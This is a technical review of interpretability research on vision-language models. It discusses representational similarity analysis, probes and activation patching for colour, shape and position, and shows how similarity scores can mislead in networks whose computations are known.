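Each object covers a 4 × 4 block of image tokens. At every layer, Song and colleagues averaged the vectors in this block and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of images, which gives one model similarity matrix for each question. They correlated both matrices with two target matrices of ones and zeros, one for shape and one for colour.

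The vision encoder never receives the question, so its output is identical in the two runs. Any difference between the matrices must arise inside the language model.

Shape had a higher alignment score than colour under both questions. The shape score was lower and the colour score higher under the colour question than under the shape question.

Song and colleagues also subtracted one matrix from the other. In layers 16, 19 and 22, most pairs of different shapes were less similar under the shape question, while pairs with the same shape were about as similar as before or slightly more so. The effect for colour was subtler. By layers 25 and 28, pairs with the same colour were more similar under the colour question. The effect at layer 25 could still influence the answer, but the effect at layer 28 could not, because the language model has 28 layers and no attention head uses the image tokens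 after the last one.

### Why shape scores higher under both questions

Part of shape's lead could come from the averaging. A square fills more of its block than a cross or a star does, so the amount of background in the averaged vector varies with shape but not with colour. But that amount is the same under both questions, so it cannot by itself explain why the scores change.

An imbalance can also start in the vision encoder. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, an encoder that places images and text in a shared space. The study computed similarities among plain coloured images, among grey colour words and among coloured colour words. Adding words to colours reduced the similarity among images much more than adding colours to words did. When a word and its ink colour conflicted, CLIP matched the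 image to the right word 97.8% of the time and to the right ink colour only about 20%. This is a parallel rather than an explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL has a different encoder and words are a special kind of shape.

Cheng and Jing (2025), in *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models*, report a similar imbalance between an image's content and style, using methods adapted from neuroscience. In the large VLM they studied, the vision encoder preserved style while becoming more selective for content, and the language model then amplified content and weakened style. Prompts shifted the balance modestly, but content remained dominant in the deeper layers. If their measures are relative, as alignment scores are, a gain for content could reflect only a loss for style.

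### How the colour score can rise when colour has not changed

The 36 images form 630 pairs. Each of the six shapes appears in six images, which make 15 pairs, so 90 pairs share a shape. Another 90 share a colour. No pair shares both, because there is only one image of each combination. The remaining 450 pairs share neither.

If the diagonal is left out, both targets have a mean of 90/630 = 1/7 and a variance of 1/7 × 6/7 = 6/49. Their product is zero for every pair, so

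covariance = 0 − (1/7 × 1/7) = −1/49

correlation = (−1/49) / (6/49) = −1/6

This is the same overlap that gave −1/2 in the four-trial example, weakened by the larger number of shapes and colours. To see what it does to the scores, suppose that

similarity = constant + *s* × shape target + *c* × colour target

The alignment scores are then

shape score = (*s* − *c*/6) / √(*s*² + *c*² − *sc*/3)

colour score = (*c* − *s*/6) / √(*s*² + *c*² − *sc*/3)

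The table compares one possible result for the shape question with two for the colour question.

| | Shape weight *s* | Colour weight *c* | Shape score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape question | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Colour question, if shape weakens | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Colour question, if colour strengthens | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

In the middle row, the colour score nearly doubles although the weight on colour is unchanged. This is partly because the colour score compares the 90 same-colour pairs with the other 540, and 90 of those 540 share a shape. When shape has less weight, the same-shape pairs become less similar, so the same-colour pairs stand out more. The correlation also divides by the total variation in similarity, which shrinks as the shape weight falls.

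The two versions of the colour question have identical scores because, in this simple model, the scores depend only on the ratio of the weights. The published pattern therefore shows that colour became stronger relative to shape, but it doesn't show whether colour itself became stronger or shape became weaker.

Song and colleagues do not say whether they left out the diagonal. On the full 36 × 36 table, the two targets are uncorrelated. But if the diagonal follows the same formula as the other entries, weakening shape alone still raises the colour score from 0.32 to 0.45, because the score is divided by total variation. Keeping the diagonal would also inflate both scores.

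### Separating the two weights

As in the four-trial example, regression on both targets would recover the weights. With this design, the regression needs only the average similarities of the same-shape pairs, the same-colour pairs and the 450 pairs that share neither, but Song and colleagues do not report these averages.

Neuroscientists have used regression to study much the same question. In *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017) showed 12 people clips of five kinds of animal engaged in four kinds of behaviour. Participants watched for repeats of the kind of animal in half of the runs and for repeats of the behaviour in the other half. For each task, the researchers fitted a single regression that included a target for each property. Attending to behaviour made activity in several brain areas distinguish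 behaviours better, and attending to the kind of animal did the same for animals in ventral temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

However, Nastase and colleagues ranked and standardised the dissimilarities before fitting. Standardising brings back the division by total variation. For the first two rows of the table, a standardised regression would give colour coefficients of 0.33 and 0.48, although its weight is 0.10 in both. The regression needs to use the raw similarities to avoid this.

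The difference matrices are more informative than the scores because they use raw similarities. They support a real change in how the tokens encode shape. In layers 16–22, the shape question lowered similarity for most of the 540 pairs with different shapes. Only 90 of those pairs share a colour, and a change in the colour code alone would hardly affect the other 450.

The evidence for colour is weaker, because every same-colour pair is also a different-shape pair. If the colour question only made shapes less distinct, raising the similarity of all 540 different-shape pairs by 0.05, the same-colour pairs would rise by the same amount, and their blocks in the difference matrix would look like a colour effect. Colour has gained weight only if the similarity of same-colour pairs rose more than that of the 450 pairs that share neither shape nor colour. Song and colleagues do not describe this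 comparison.

### Projections onto colour and shape vectors

Another of their experiments measures colour and shape separately. Song and colleagues built a concept vector for each colour and each shape from 1,000 images with no text in front of them. The vector for "red", for example, is

(average of all red objects − average of all objects), scaled to length 1

A separate direction for red was computed for each of the 16 positions in an object's block. The dot product of each image token with the direction for its position, averaged over the block, measures how strongly the tokens encode red.

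Savietto and colleagues had used the same subtraction and tested the resulting vectors by intervention. After they replaced the "red" component of the image tokens with "blue", a Qwen model described the red rose in a photograph as blue. Vectors made from averages worked better in these tests than vectors from trained probes.

Dot products avoid the main problem with the alignment scores because they don't divide by the total variation or by the length of the activation vector. Savietto and colleagues also found that colour and shape occupy largely independent directions. A weaker shape component should therefore leave the projection onto a colour vector almost unchanged.

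Song and colleagues averaged projections over 5,000 images with several objects. They compared the instructions "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" and "Focus on the color of each object in the image" with a caption that listed the objects. The colour instruction raised the projections onto each object's own colour and had little effect on shape. The shape instruction did the reverse, and its effect was larger. Colour projections were also higher under the colour instruction than under the shape instruction, which is the relevant contrast for the RSA result. The higher colour score in RSA therefore probably reflects a stronger colour code, at least in part, although Song and colleagues used different images and wording.

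As a control, Song and colleagues measured projections onto colours and shapes that were absent from the image. These changed much less, so the instructions did not simply strengthen every colour or every shape. But projections onto absent shapes were lower under the shape instruction than under the colour instruction, and projections onto absent colours were higher. Song and colleagues interpret this as active suppression of the attributes that were not selected.

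Amplifying the attributes an object has should slightly lower its projection onto absent ones, even without any suppression, because of how the vectors are constructed. Before scaling, each colour vector is a deviation from the overall average, so the six vectors add up to zero if all colours are equally common. If they are also equally long, strengthening an object's own colour by one unit lowers its projection onto the other five colours by an average of one fifth of a unit.

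Song and colleagues fixed the projection directions without any text, so if a question moved some colour information into new directions, RSA would detect the change but the projections would miss it. The RSA result is based on 36 images and one model. The researchers repeated most of their experiments with InternVL3-8B, but not the RSA, and it would be useful to run it on a second model.

### Changing or freezing an object's tokens

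The remaining experiments concern questions that pick out one object, such as "What object is left of the blue square?". A probe predicted from an object's image tokens whether the question referred to that object. Its accuracy was near chance in early layers and peaked in middle to late ones. When the text before the image contained no question, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

Song and colleagues extracted a direction for this mark by comparing the same object when a question did and did not refer to it. Adding the direction to an object's tokens made the model treat that object as relevant. In one image with a single green shape, the model counted two after the researchers added the direction to the tokens of a blue cross. This worked about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes/no and spatial questions.

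The selected object's colour and shape both become stronger in its tokens several layers after the mark first becomes readable. The same happens with two overlapping objects when the prompt asks for the one in front or the one behind. This differs from the effect in the RSA experiment, where the object is always the same and the question selects one of its attributes.

To test whether the later strengthening matters, Song and colleagues froze the selected object's tokens from a chosen layer onwards, keeping their vectors the same while the rest of the network ran normally. They measured the logit of the selected object's colour minus the logit of the other object's colour, and did the same for shape. Freezing reduced this difference at every starting layer, including the last layers, and more so when it began earlier.

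Freezing blocks every update to those tokens, though, not just the ones that strengthen colour and shape. An early freeze can also prevent the mark from forming. The late freezes are better evidence because the mark is already present by then, but they could also block changes unrelated to colour or shape.

A more targeted experiment added or subtracted concept vectors at layers 20, 22 and 24. The logit gap changed much more when the vectors were applied to the selected object's tokens than when they were applied to the other object's. The answer therefore depends on how strongly the selected object's tokens encode its attributes. The researchers chose the size of the change, so the experiment doesn't show how much the change caused by the question itself contributes to the answer.

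Other studies suggest that this contribution is often small. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that image tokens often keep a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their own input vectors through the middle layers, while text tokens often fall below 0.4 by layer 4. A cosine of 0.8 still leaves room for change, since 36% of the vector's squared length is then orthogonal to the input vector. But *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that replacing image tokens with versions from earlier layers barely affected the models' answers.

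These findings are compatible with the freezing result. Song and colleagues measured a difference between logits, which can shrink considerably without changing the answer. Prompt order also matters, because if the image comes before the question, the question does not affect the image tokens and a replacement has no such effect to remove.

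## Tracing position back to the vision encoder with probes and patching

In Qwen2-VL, RSA shows that the caption's comma tokens contain information about object positions in the image, most strongly in layers 14–17, but it cannot show how the image tokens came to contain that information. The vision encoder may have supplied it, or the language model may have computed it in its early layers, since it receives the image tokens in a fixed order and could use that order to compare the objects' positions.

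Cui and colleagues tried to separate these two sources in five VLMs: Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Pixtral 12B. In one task, three coloured squares form a row or column, and the prompt always names the middle one, as in "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Other sets use different shapes or pictures of everyday objects. On these three sets, the Qwen models and Gemma answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Pixtral scored only 55–63%, when guessing between the two unnamed objects would score 50%.

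### When position takes effect at the last token

In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the last token transfers the requested square's position only in layers 20–22, before colour replaces position. The RSA peak for position starts slightly earlier, spanning layers 18–21. This is expected because RSA detects position as soon as it affects the similarities between trials. A patch at layer 18 or 19 also replaces the position information, but attention heads in the next layers still read from the original image and question, so they can write the original position back. The answer changes only when the patch is late enough that too few of these heads remain to restore it.

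Patching cannot show how long position stays at the last token either. From layer 23 on, the inserted vector contains the colour, which determines the answer whether or not the vector still contains position. A position probe in these layers would show whether position is still there.

The same sequence appears in the other models, in layers 18–21 of 28 for Qwen2-VL-2B and 22–25 of 36 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Squares arranged diagonally give the same result as squares arranged in rows and columns.

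### Position probes and strips in the background

Cui and colleagues looked for position information in the image tokens entering the language model by training linear probes on them. One probe classified a square's tokens as left, middle or right, and another did the same for columns. After training on 90 images, the probes were almost perfect on 30 others. However, six colours in three places give 120 orderings, so the test images differed from the training images only in the order of the colours. A probe could succeed by using each token's place in the image, without any information about how the objects are arranged.

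To deal with this, Cui and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they shifted the whole row left or right, so that the last square of the left-shifted row was in the same place as the first square of the right-shifted row. They then trained one probe on both layouts. The shared place has two different correct labels, so a probe that used only position in the image could get at most five in every six squares right, or 83%. In Gemma, accuracy was 81% at the start of the encoder and 99% by layer 10. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it rose from 23% to almost 100%. The encoders therefore represent an object's position relative to the others. They also represent absolute position, since a probe trained on one layout did badly on the other.

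Cui and colleagues also applied the original probes, trained only on the squares, to all the other tokens. The probes mostly gave the background above and below a square the same label as the square, so the predictions formed vertical strips across the image. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that background tokens encode the order of nearby objects.

At least in Gemma, part of the pattern has a simpler source, the learned vector that the encoder adds to its input for each patch position. The strips exist before the first attention layer, where the probe gives background tokens in a square's column a probability of 0.90 for that square's label, compared with 0.20 for tokens elsewhere. No token has received information from another at that point, so background tokens can carry only their own coordinates. In Qwen2-VL, position enters the encoder only through attention, and the strips form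 over the first five to ten layers.

### Swapping strips between images

To test whether the language model uses this information, Cui and colleagues exchanged strips of tokens between mirrored images. Suppose the first image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second shows them in reverse. The researchers replace the red strip on the left of the first image with the red strip from the right of the second. They also replace the blue strip on the right of the first image with the blue strip from the left of the second. Every place keeps its colour, but the left side now contains tokens that the encoder computed for the right side, and vice versa.

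After the swap, Qwen2-VL-7B answers "blue". If the language model relied only on the tokens' positions in the sequence, it would still answer that the red square is to the left of the green one. The swap works on the encoder's output and on the language model's residual stream up to about layer 23. Swapping only the squares' own tokens has a weak effect.

This is good evidence that the language model uses position information from the encoder, but weaker evidence about which background tokens matter. The image has 12 × 12 tokens and each strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the image, the swap replaces 96 of the 144 tokens, compared with eight when only the squares are swapped. Patching the background without the squares would be a useful further test.

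Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, also found that strips had more effect than objects alone in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral. They inserted image tokens from a scene in which two objects had swapped places. Averaged over all layers, inserting every image token changed the answer in 51–69% of cases, while inserting only the tokens for the two objects and their strips changed it in 34% for LLaVA, 12% for InternVL and 5% for Pixtral. The higher rates for inserting every token are unsurprising, because doing so in an early layer amounts to showing the model the other image. The low rates for strips suggest that the remaining tokens also carry information about the arrangement.

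### What the language model can do without the encoder's help

Cui and colleagues then removed the encoder's position information as far as they could. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60% for squares, 62% for shapes and 43% for pictures of objects. Gemma scored 54–64%.

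Cui and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 33% and infer that the language model can partly compensate. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this when compared with the 50% that a model would get by avoiding the named object.

Patching gives better support. With the encoder's information removed, swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers (roughly 11–20) changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but swapping them earlier did not, so the language model must have built up position information in those tokens itself. The test covers only questions the weakened model still answered correctly, so it shows what the language model can do rather than what it usually does. The removal may also have been incomplete in Gemma, because background tokens from an empty image probably still contain their own coordinates.

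The rebuilt position information was almost entirely relative, whereas strips from the intact encoder carried both relative and absolute position. This could help explain why RSA detects mainly relative position at the last token of the Qwen models, although later heads might also select only the relative part of the encoder's output.

Pixtral seems to depend on the language model alone for position. Swapping strips affected its answers only in layers 8–17, the same layers in which swapping objects worked after the removal. Position can therefore originate in different parts of different VLMs, and similar layer profiles at the last token would not reveal the difference.

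### Correcting errors on photographs

Cui and colleagues next tried to correct mistakes on questions about whether one object in a COCO photograph is to the left or right of another, or above or below it. An answer counted as correct only if the model got it right with the options in both orders. They added the probes' directions, multiplied by a strength α, to every image token. In Qwen2-VL-2B, this corrected up to 55% of errors.

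That figure depends on picking the best α for each question, which requires knowing the right answer. The table shows the share of errors corrected under stricter conditions, with random directions for comparison.

| How the researchers chose α | Qwen2-VL-2B, probe | Qwen2-VL-2B, random | Gemma, probe | Gemma, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value for each question | 54.5% | 13.1% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
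| Best single value per direction type | 42.6% | 13.1% | 26.8% | 7.7% |
| Chosen on other errors, left/right | 32.3% | 16.1% | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Chosen on other errors, above/below | 38.1% | 19.0% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

The last two rows are based on only 21 to 41 errors each. The intervention also makes some correct answers wrong. At a fixed strength of 6, it raised Qwen2-VL-2B's overall accuracy from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because Gemma now got 18.5% of its previously correct answers wrong.

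It is also unclear why the intervention works. The published formula adds the same vector to every image token, so it does not increase the difference between tokens on the left and right. The added vector may instead make the language model rely more on position in general. This would fit the finding that directions from a left/right probe corrected 33% of above/below errors, almost as many as directions from an above/below probe (35%). Cui and colleagues see that result as evidence of a shared code for "first" and "second". Either way, the directions clearly affect spatial answers, but the corrections are weak evidence that the original errors came from faint position information in the encoder.

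### Position IDs in an object's own patches

Assouel and colleagues place position information in a much smaller part of the image. They asked models for the colour of a named shape and exchanged the position IDs of two objects in the attention keys. If *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the average keys for objects in places 0 and 1, the change for the object in place 0 is

new key = old key + α(*d*₁ − *d*₀)

The object in place 1 gets the opposite change. Assouel and colleagues altered only the patches covered by the two objects, in the layers that contain the 20 strongest feature retrieval heads. They report that this redirected colour retrieval very effectively in all six models they tested, and they conclude that position IDs are stored in each object's patches.

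The apparent conflict with Cui and colleagues, who found that swapping the objects' tokens was not enough, arises mostly because the two experiments concern different stages. The strips matter for the whole computation, including working out which square is to the left of the green one. The key swap acts only in the layers where feature retrieval heads look up a colour by its position. The object's own patches are the most likely place to find that colour, so their keys should matter most.

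One of Cui and colleagues' results supports such a lookup. Swapping strips in layers 20–22 still changes the answer, even though the last token already contains the position of the requested square by then. At that depth, the swap probably works by changing what later heads retrieve from that position.

However, the difference in stages does not explain everything. Cui and colleagues also swapped the squares' tokens at each layer of the language model. A swap just before the feature retrieval layers changes the keys those layers compute, but its effect was still weak.

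The size of the intervention may account for this. Assouel and colleagues set α to 2. Before the change, the position parts of the two objects' keys differ by *d*₀ − *d*₁. Afterwards they differ by

(*d*₀ − *d*₁) − 2α(*d*₀ − *d*₁) = −3(*d*₀ − *d*₁)

The key swap thus reverses the difference and triples it. Inserting squares from a mirrored image is closer to α = 1, which reverses the difference at its natural size. Other position signals, such as the background or the tokens' order in the sequence, could be strong enough to outweigh the natural-size reversal but not the tripled one.

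The key swap therefore shows that a strong position signal in an object's own patches is enough to redirect the lookup. Assouel and colleagues did not alter background keys, so the swap does not rule out position information in the background.

### Linear position IDs in the words of a question

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced position from the image tokens into the text. They asked a model the same question, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat, about a photograph and its mirror image. They then replaced the activations of one group of tokens at one layer with those from the mirrored run. Replacing the image tokens affected the answer in early layers, replacing the object names affected it only in a narrow band of middle layers, and replacing all the text tokens had a growing effect in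 later layers. RSA suggests the same route for captions, where position appears at the description of an object before it appears at the last token.

To isolate the position information at an object's name, Kang and colleagues showed 11 VLMs synthetic images with objects in different cells of a 4 × 4 grid. For each object, they took the activation at its name and subtracted the object's average over all 16 cells. They then averaged the results over many objects to get one vector per cell, which they call a spatial ID. It is a position ID in Assouel and colleagues' sense, but estimated at the words of a question.

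In a simplified model of how such a vector arises, each image token is the sum of a content part and a position part. A head at the word "dog" attends to the dog's patch and copies both. Subtracting the average over places removes the content, so that

spatial ID at place *p* ≈ *M* × (ψ(*p*) − average of ψ over all places)

Here ψ(*p*) is the model's encoding of place *p*, and *M* is a matrix shared by all places. In some cases, a linear fit of this kind with three dimensions explained about 85% of the variance in the spatial IDs. This is modest evidence for the linear model, because any code that varies smoothly over a small grid would probably fit fairly well.

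Kang and colleagues tested the IDs more directly by adding the ID for one side to the activation of an object's name and subtracting the ID for the other. This reversed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in about 64% of cases (the median over models), compared with 29.5% for noise vectors of the same length. They scaled the IDs to five times the length of the word's activation, which helps explain why noise had such a large effect. The experiment shows that position IDs can control the answer, but a much smaller vector would better test their normal influence.

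Position IDs may also appear at words that describe features. In one experiment, two objects kept their places but swapped colours. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at colour words changed the answer much more than replacing those at other words. Each colour word apparently encoded the position of the object with that colour, which is what ID retrieval heads should do in a caption.

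When Song, Paperno and Gatt inserted image tokens from a scene in which two objects had swapped places, the position measured at the objects' names in later layers shifted towards the new arrangement. The position information in the text therefore depends causally on the image tokens. Neither an RSA profile nor a probe at the words could establish this dependence.

Kang and colleagues also used position IDs to look for the cause of errors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B, wrong answers tended to coincide with IDs that pointed the wrong way, so the later layers were using faulty information. Inserting the correct IDs at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4 percentage points. In Llama, inserting them raised accuracy by only about one point, and only in middle layers. These results, along with tests that blurred parts of the image, led them to suspect LLaVA's vision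 encoder and, in Llama, the transfer from image to text. The diagnosis for Llama is less certain because it already did well on these images and had little room to improve.

### Decoding which patches belong together

A model cannot tell from position alone where one object ends and another begins, so a position ID for a whole object requires some way of grouping its patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision encoders represent this grouping. They trained probes to predict whether two patches from a photograph belong to the same object.

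The most successful probe computes

probability = σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*)

where *x* and *y* are the activations of the two patches, *W* is a learned matrix, *b* is a learned constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In DINOv2-Large, this probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different objects" would be right for 72.6%, so the probe eliminated about 64% of the errors of that simple strategy. It eliminated 38% in CLIP, the type of encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, and only 14% in MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images.

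A linear probe did worse because it scores each patch separately and adds the two scores, which limits it for any relation between two tokens. If patches of object A score *a* and patches of object B score *b*, the same-object pairs total 2*a* and 2*b*, while a mixed pair totals *a* + *b*, halfway between them. No threshold can separate the mixed pair from both same-object pairs. The product *x*ᵀ*Wy* avoids this problem because it can be high whenever the two patches match.

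RSA uses cosine similarity, which is also a product of two vectors but gives every direction equal weight. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned matrix with cosine similarity, the probe became less accurate. RSA on individual patches could therefore miss grouping information that a probe finds, if that information occupies only a few directions.

The grouping signal was strongest around layer 18 of 24 in DINOv2-Large. In a test image with two identical cars, the middle layers represented the cars as separate objects, but later layers increasingly represented them as one. The patches' coordinates also became harder to decode near the end of the encoder. Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder uses position to separate identical objects and then discards it.

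At layer 18, they also took the part of the activations that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. A standard measure of overlap with the correct object outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Shuffling could have disrupted other information as well, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks. None of their experiments included a language model, so whether VLMs use this signal to assign position IDs is still unknown.

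### What RSA, probes and patching can locate

For Qwen2-VL-7B, the three methods together give a fairly complete path from the image to the answer:

| Information | Method | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the encoder's image tokens | Probes | Readable within the first 5–10 encoder layers |
| Position in strips of image tokens | Patching | Affects the answer up to about language-model layer 23 |
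| Position at the caption's commas | RSA | Peaks in 14–17 |
| Position at the last token | RSA | Peaks in 18–21 |
| Position at the last token | Patching | Determines the answer in 20–22 |
| Colour and shape at the last token | RSA | Peaks in 23–26 |
| Colour at the last token | Patching | Determines the answer from 23 |

Probes are the best of the three methods for finding where information first becomes readable, and applying them to every token revealed the strips. But a probe can read information that the model hasn't computed. In Gemma, a probe identifies a square's position perfectly before the first attention layer because the input contains each patch's coordinates. A probe also cannot show that later layers use the information it reads.

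Patching can show this, but only for the tokens and layers that the researcher replaces. It can miss information that exists in several places, as when swapping the squares alone barely changes the answer. It can also miss information that reaches the language model by a second route. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips in the encoder's final output had no effect, but the same swap from layer 1 of the language model onwards changed the answer. This model also feeds features from intermediate encoder layers into the first layers of the language model, which can overwrite the patch. A researcher who patched only the encoder's final output might have concluded that the encoder was not the source.

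RSA locates the layers where position accounts for much of the similarity between trials at a chosen token. It works well for text tokens, which start with no image information, so a rise in position alignment means that position information has reached them. A high score at image tokens would be much harder to interpret, because tokens in the same place can resemble each other from the start. RSA also usually compares one vector per trial, so it would not have revealed the strips unless someone had thought to include background tokens.

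The layer ranges in the table come from different tasks and images, so a gap of one or two layers between methods does not establish which event comes first. Running all three methods on the same trials would make the comparison much more precise.

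## Networks with known computations where similarity scores mislead

No one knows in advance what each layer of Qwen2-VL computes, so researchers can check its RSA profiles only against other imperfect methods, such as probes and patching. Small networks allow a stricter test because the experimenter can decide what the network must compute, confirm that it does so, and then check whether the RSA results correctly reflect that computation.

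### An easy and a hard feature in one network

In *What shapes feature representations?*, an early study of this kind, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can detect, and the other half carried a hard feature, which no weighted sum can detect. The similarity matrices of networks that learned to report both features closely resembled those of networks that learned only the easy one.

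In their image experiments, two networks trained to classify objects by shape had similarity matrices that correlated at 0.62 on average, the same as two untrained networks. The correlation was only 0.41 for two networks trained on texture, a harder task.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied the cause in more detail. Their basic experiment used a four-layer feed-forward network with 32 binary inputs and two outputs:

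easy feature = *A*

hard feature = (*W* + *X* + *Y* + *Z*) mod 2

The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of its four inputs are 1. The other 27 inputs are noise. The two features are independent, and each determines one output, so they play the same role once the network has computed them. By the end of training, the network computed both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

Nevertheless, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments.

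As in the four-trial example, the feature with more variance dominates the similarities. Suppose the two features occupy perpendicular directions and the remaining variance is spread thinly over many others. Writing each feature as +1 or −1, and subtracting the average activation first, the similarity of two trials is roughly

0.50 × (product of their easy values) + 0.05 × (product of their hard values)

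With many trials the two products are uncorrelated, so the alignment scores are

easy: 0.50 / √(0.50² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.995

hard: 0.05 / √(0.50² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.10

The easy feature therefore accounts for about a hundred times as much of the variation in similarity as the hard feature does. This also explains the result from 2020. A network that outputs both features would have a correlation of 0.995 with one that encodes only the easy feature, and of 0.10 with one that encodes only the hard feature.

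Lampinen and colleagues showed that the small component still controls the answer. They took the difference between the activation patterns for a feature's two values and added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed every answer about that feature without changing any answer about the other, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because its two values were closer together.

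### Learning order, frequency and output position

The easy feature explained more of the variance than the hard one partly because the network learned it first. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

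The rest of the gap arises because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, and a network may devote a lot of variance to intermediate steps that do not match the feature's final value. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by every combination of the inputs that the hard feature depends on. Including this variance closed the gap only when the network also learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

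Features present in only 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Some of that difference arises because the variance of a yes/no feature is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of inputs that have the feature. This product is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%, so even if both features moved the activations by the same distance, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance.

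In transformers, the order of the outputs mattered too. Lampinen and colleagues trained 128 encoder–decoder transformers to read a sequence of letters and output eight of its features one at a time, in an order that varied between networks. They measured how much variance each feature explained just before the network output it. Features that were output earlier generally explained more. Output order had little effect in the encoder, which reads the letters.

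If VLMs have a similar bias, the first object in a caption could have a higher alignment score than the third even if the model encodes both equally well. Varying which object comes first would separate the effect of the object from the effect of its place in the caption.

### Two solutions with opposite distances

The many ways of computing a hard feature can also make two networks with the same function look unrelated. A two-input version of the hard feature, called exclusive or (XOR), shows how. It is 1 when exactly one of *X* and *Y* is 1. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can break this down in different ways:

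- Network A has one unit for "at least one input is 1" and another for "the inputs are not both 1". Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives XOR.
- Network B has one unit for "only *X* is 1" and another for "only *Y* is 1". Adding the two gives XOR.

The table gives the squared distances between hidden activations in these networks, and in a layer that merely copies *X* and *Y*.

| Pair of inputs | Network A | Network B | Copy of *X* and *Y* |
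|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair that differs in one input (four pairs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Networks A and B both compute XOR perfectly, yet their distances over the six pairs of inputs correlate at −1. Each network's distances have a correlation of 0 with those of the copying layer. By this measure, each network is more similar to the copying layer, which has not computed XOR, than to the other network. Both networks also have an alignment score of 0 with a target based on XOR, even though adding two units is enough to read XOR out.

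In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues found the same ordering in trained networks, though the results were less extreme. They trained networks on different pairs of features, five for each pair, and correlated their similarity matrices. Two networks computing odd-or-even sums could be less similar to each other than each was to a network computing only simple features, even when the two computed exactly the same hard features from the same inputs. The main results used Euclidean distance, and cosine distance gave a similar pattern.

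This matters for the binding problem because the pairing of colour and shape is an XOR-type property. In images with one red and one blue object, one a square and the other a circle, the red object is the square if the object on the left is either a red square or a blue circle. A layer could represent this pairing as network A or B does, ready for the next layer to use, and still score zero against a target for the pairing. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a layer has not bound features together.

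### Comparing scores for colour, shape and position

Variance bias also makes it risky to rank properties by their scores. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report an object's colour, shape and texture. Colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections, while shape explained the most in ResNets, which have them, although both kinds of network learned colour fastest. When the images contained three objects and the questions had only two possible answers, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in ResNets.

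The architecture or the training data could likewise be the reason shape scores higher than colour in Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens, so the higher score does not show that later layers rely more on shape.

In the three-object images, relations between objects, such as whether two had the same colour, explained less variance than the properties of a single object, but this bias was very weak by the last hidden layer. An object's position relative to others is also a relation, so a low score for relative position would be hard to interpret. The high scores in the Qwen models are more convincing, because this bias would lower them.

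Crossing the factors does not solve the problem, since the easy and hard features were already independent. A regression with competing targets would detect the hard feature if it had a simple code, but would give it a small weight. It could miss the feature if the network used something like the XOR codes above. Probes and interventions are better suited because they can reveal a feature that accounts for little of the variance. Plots of the first few principal components, like RSA, can miss such a feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of one network's activations, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard one.

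Interventions also have limits. *Representation biases* points out that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with methods such as regression or principal component analysis, so they can confirm that a high-variance feature matters without ever testing the low-variance one. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the answer. This is a concern for the key swap by Assouel and colleagues, which reversed the difference between two position IDs and also tripled its size.

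### A single pixel that imitates ten categories

The opposite error is a high similarity score for systems that respond to different things. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They began with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and measured how far apart the categories were in its last convolutional layer.

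They then added one pixel to every photograph, in a place that depended only on the category. They chose the ten places so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.90 with the first network's distances between categories. For example, if that network represented cats and dogs as similar, the cat and dog pixels would be close together.

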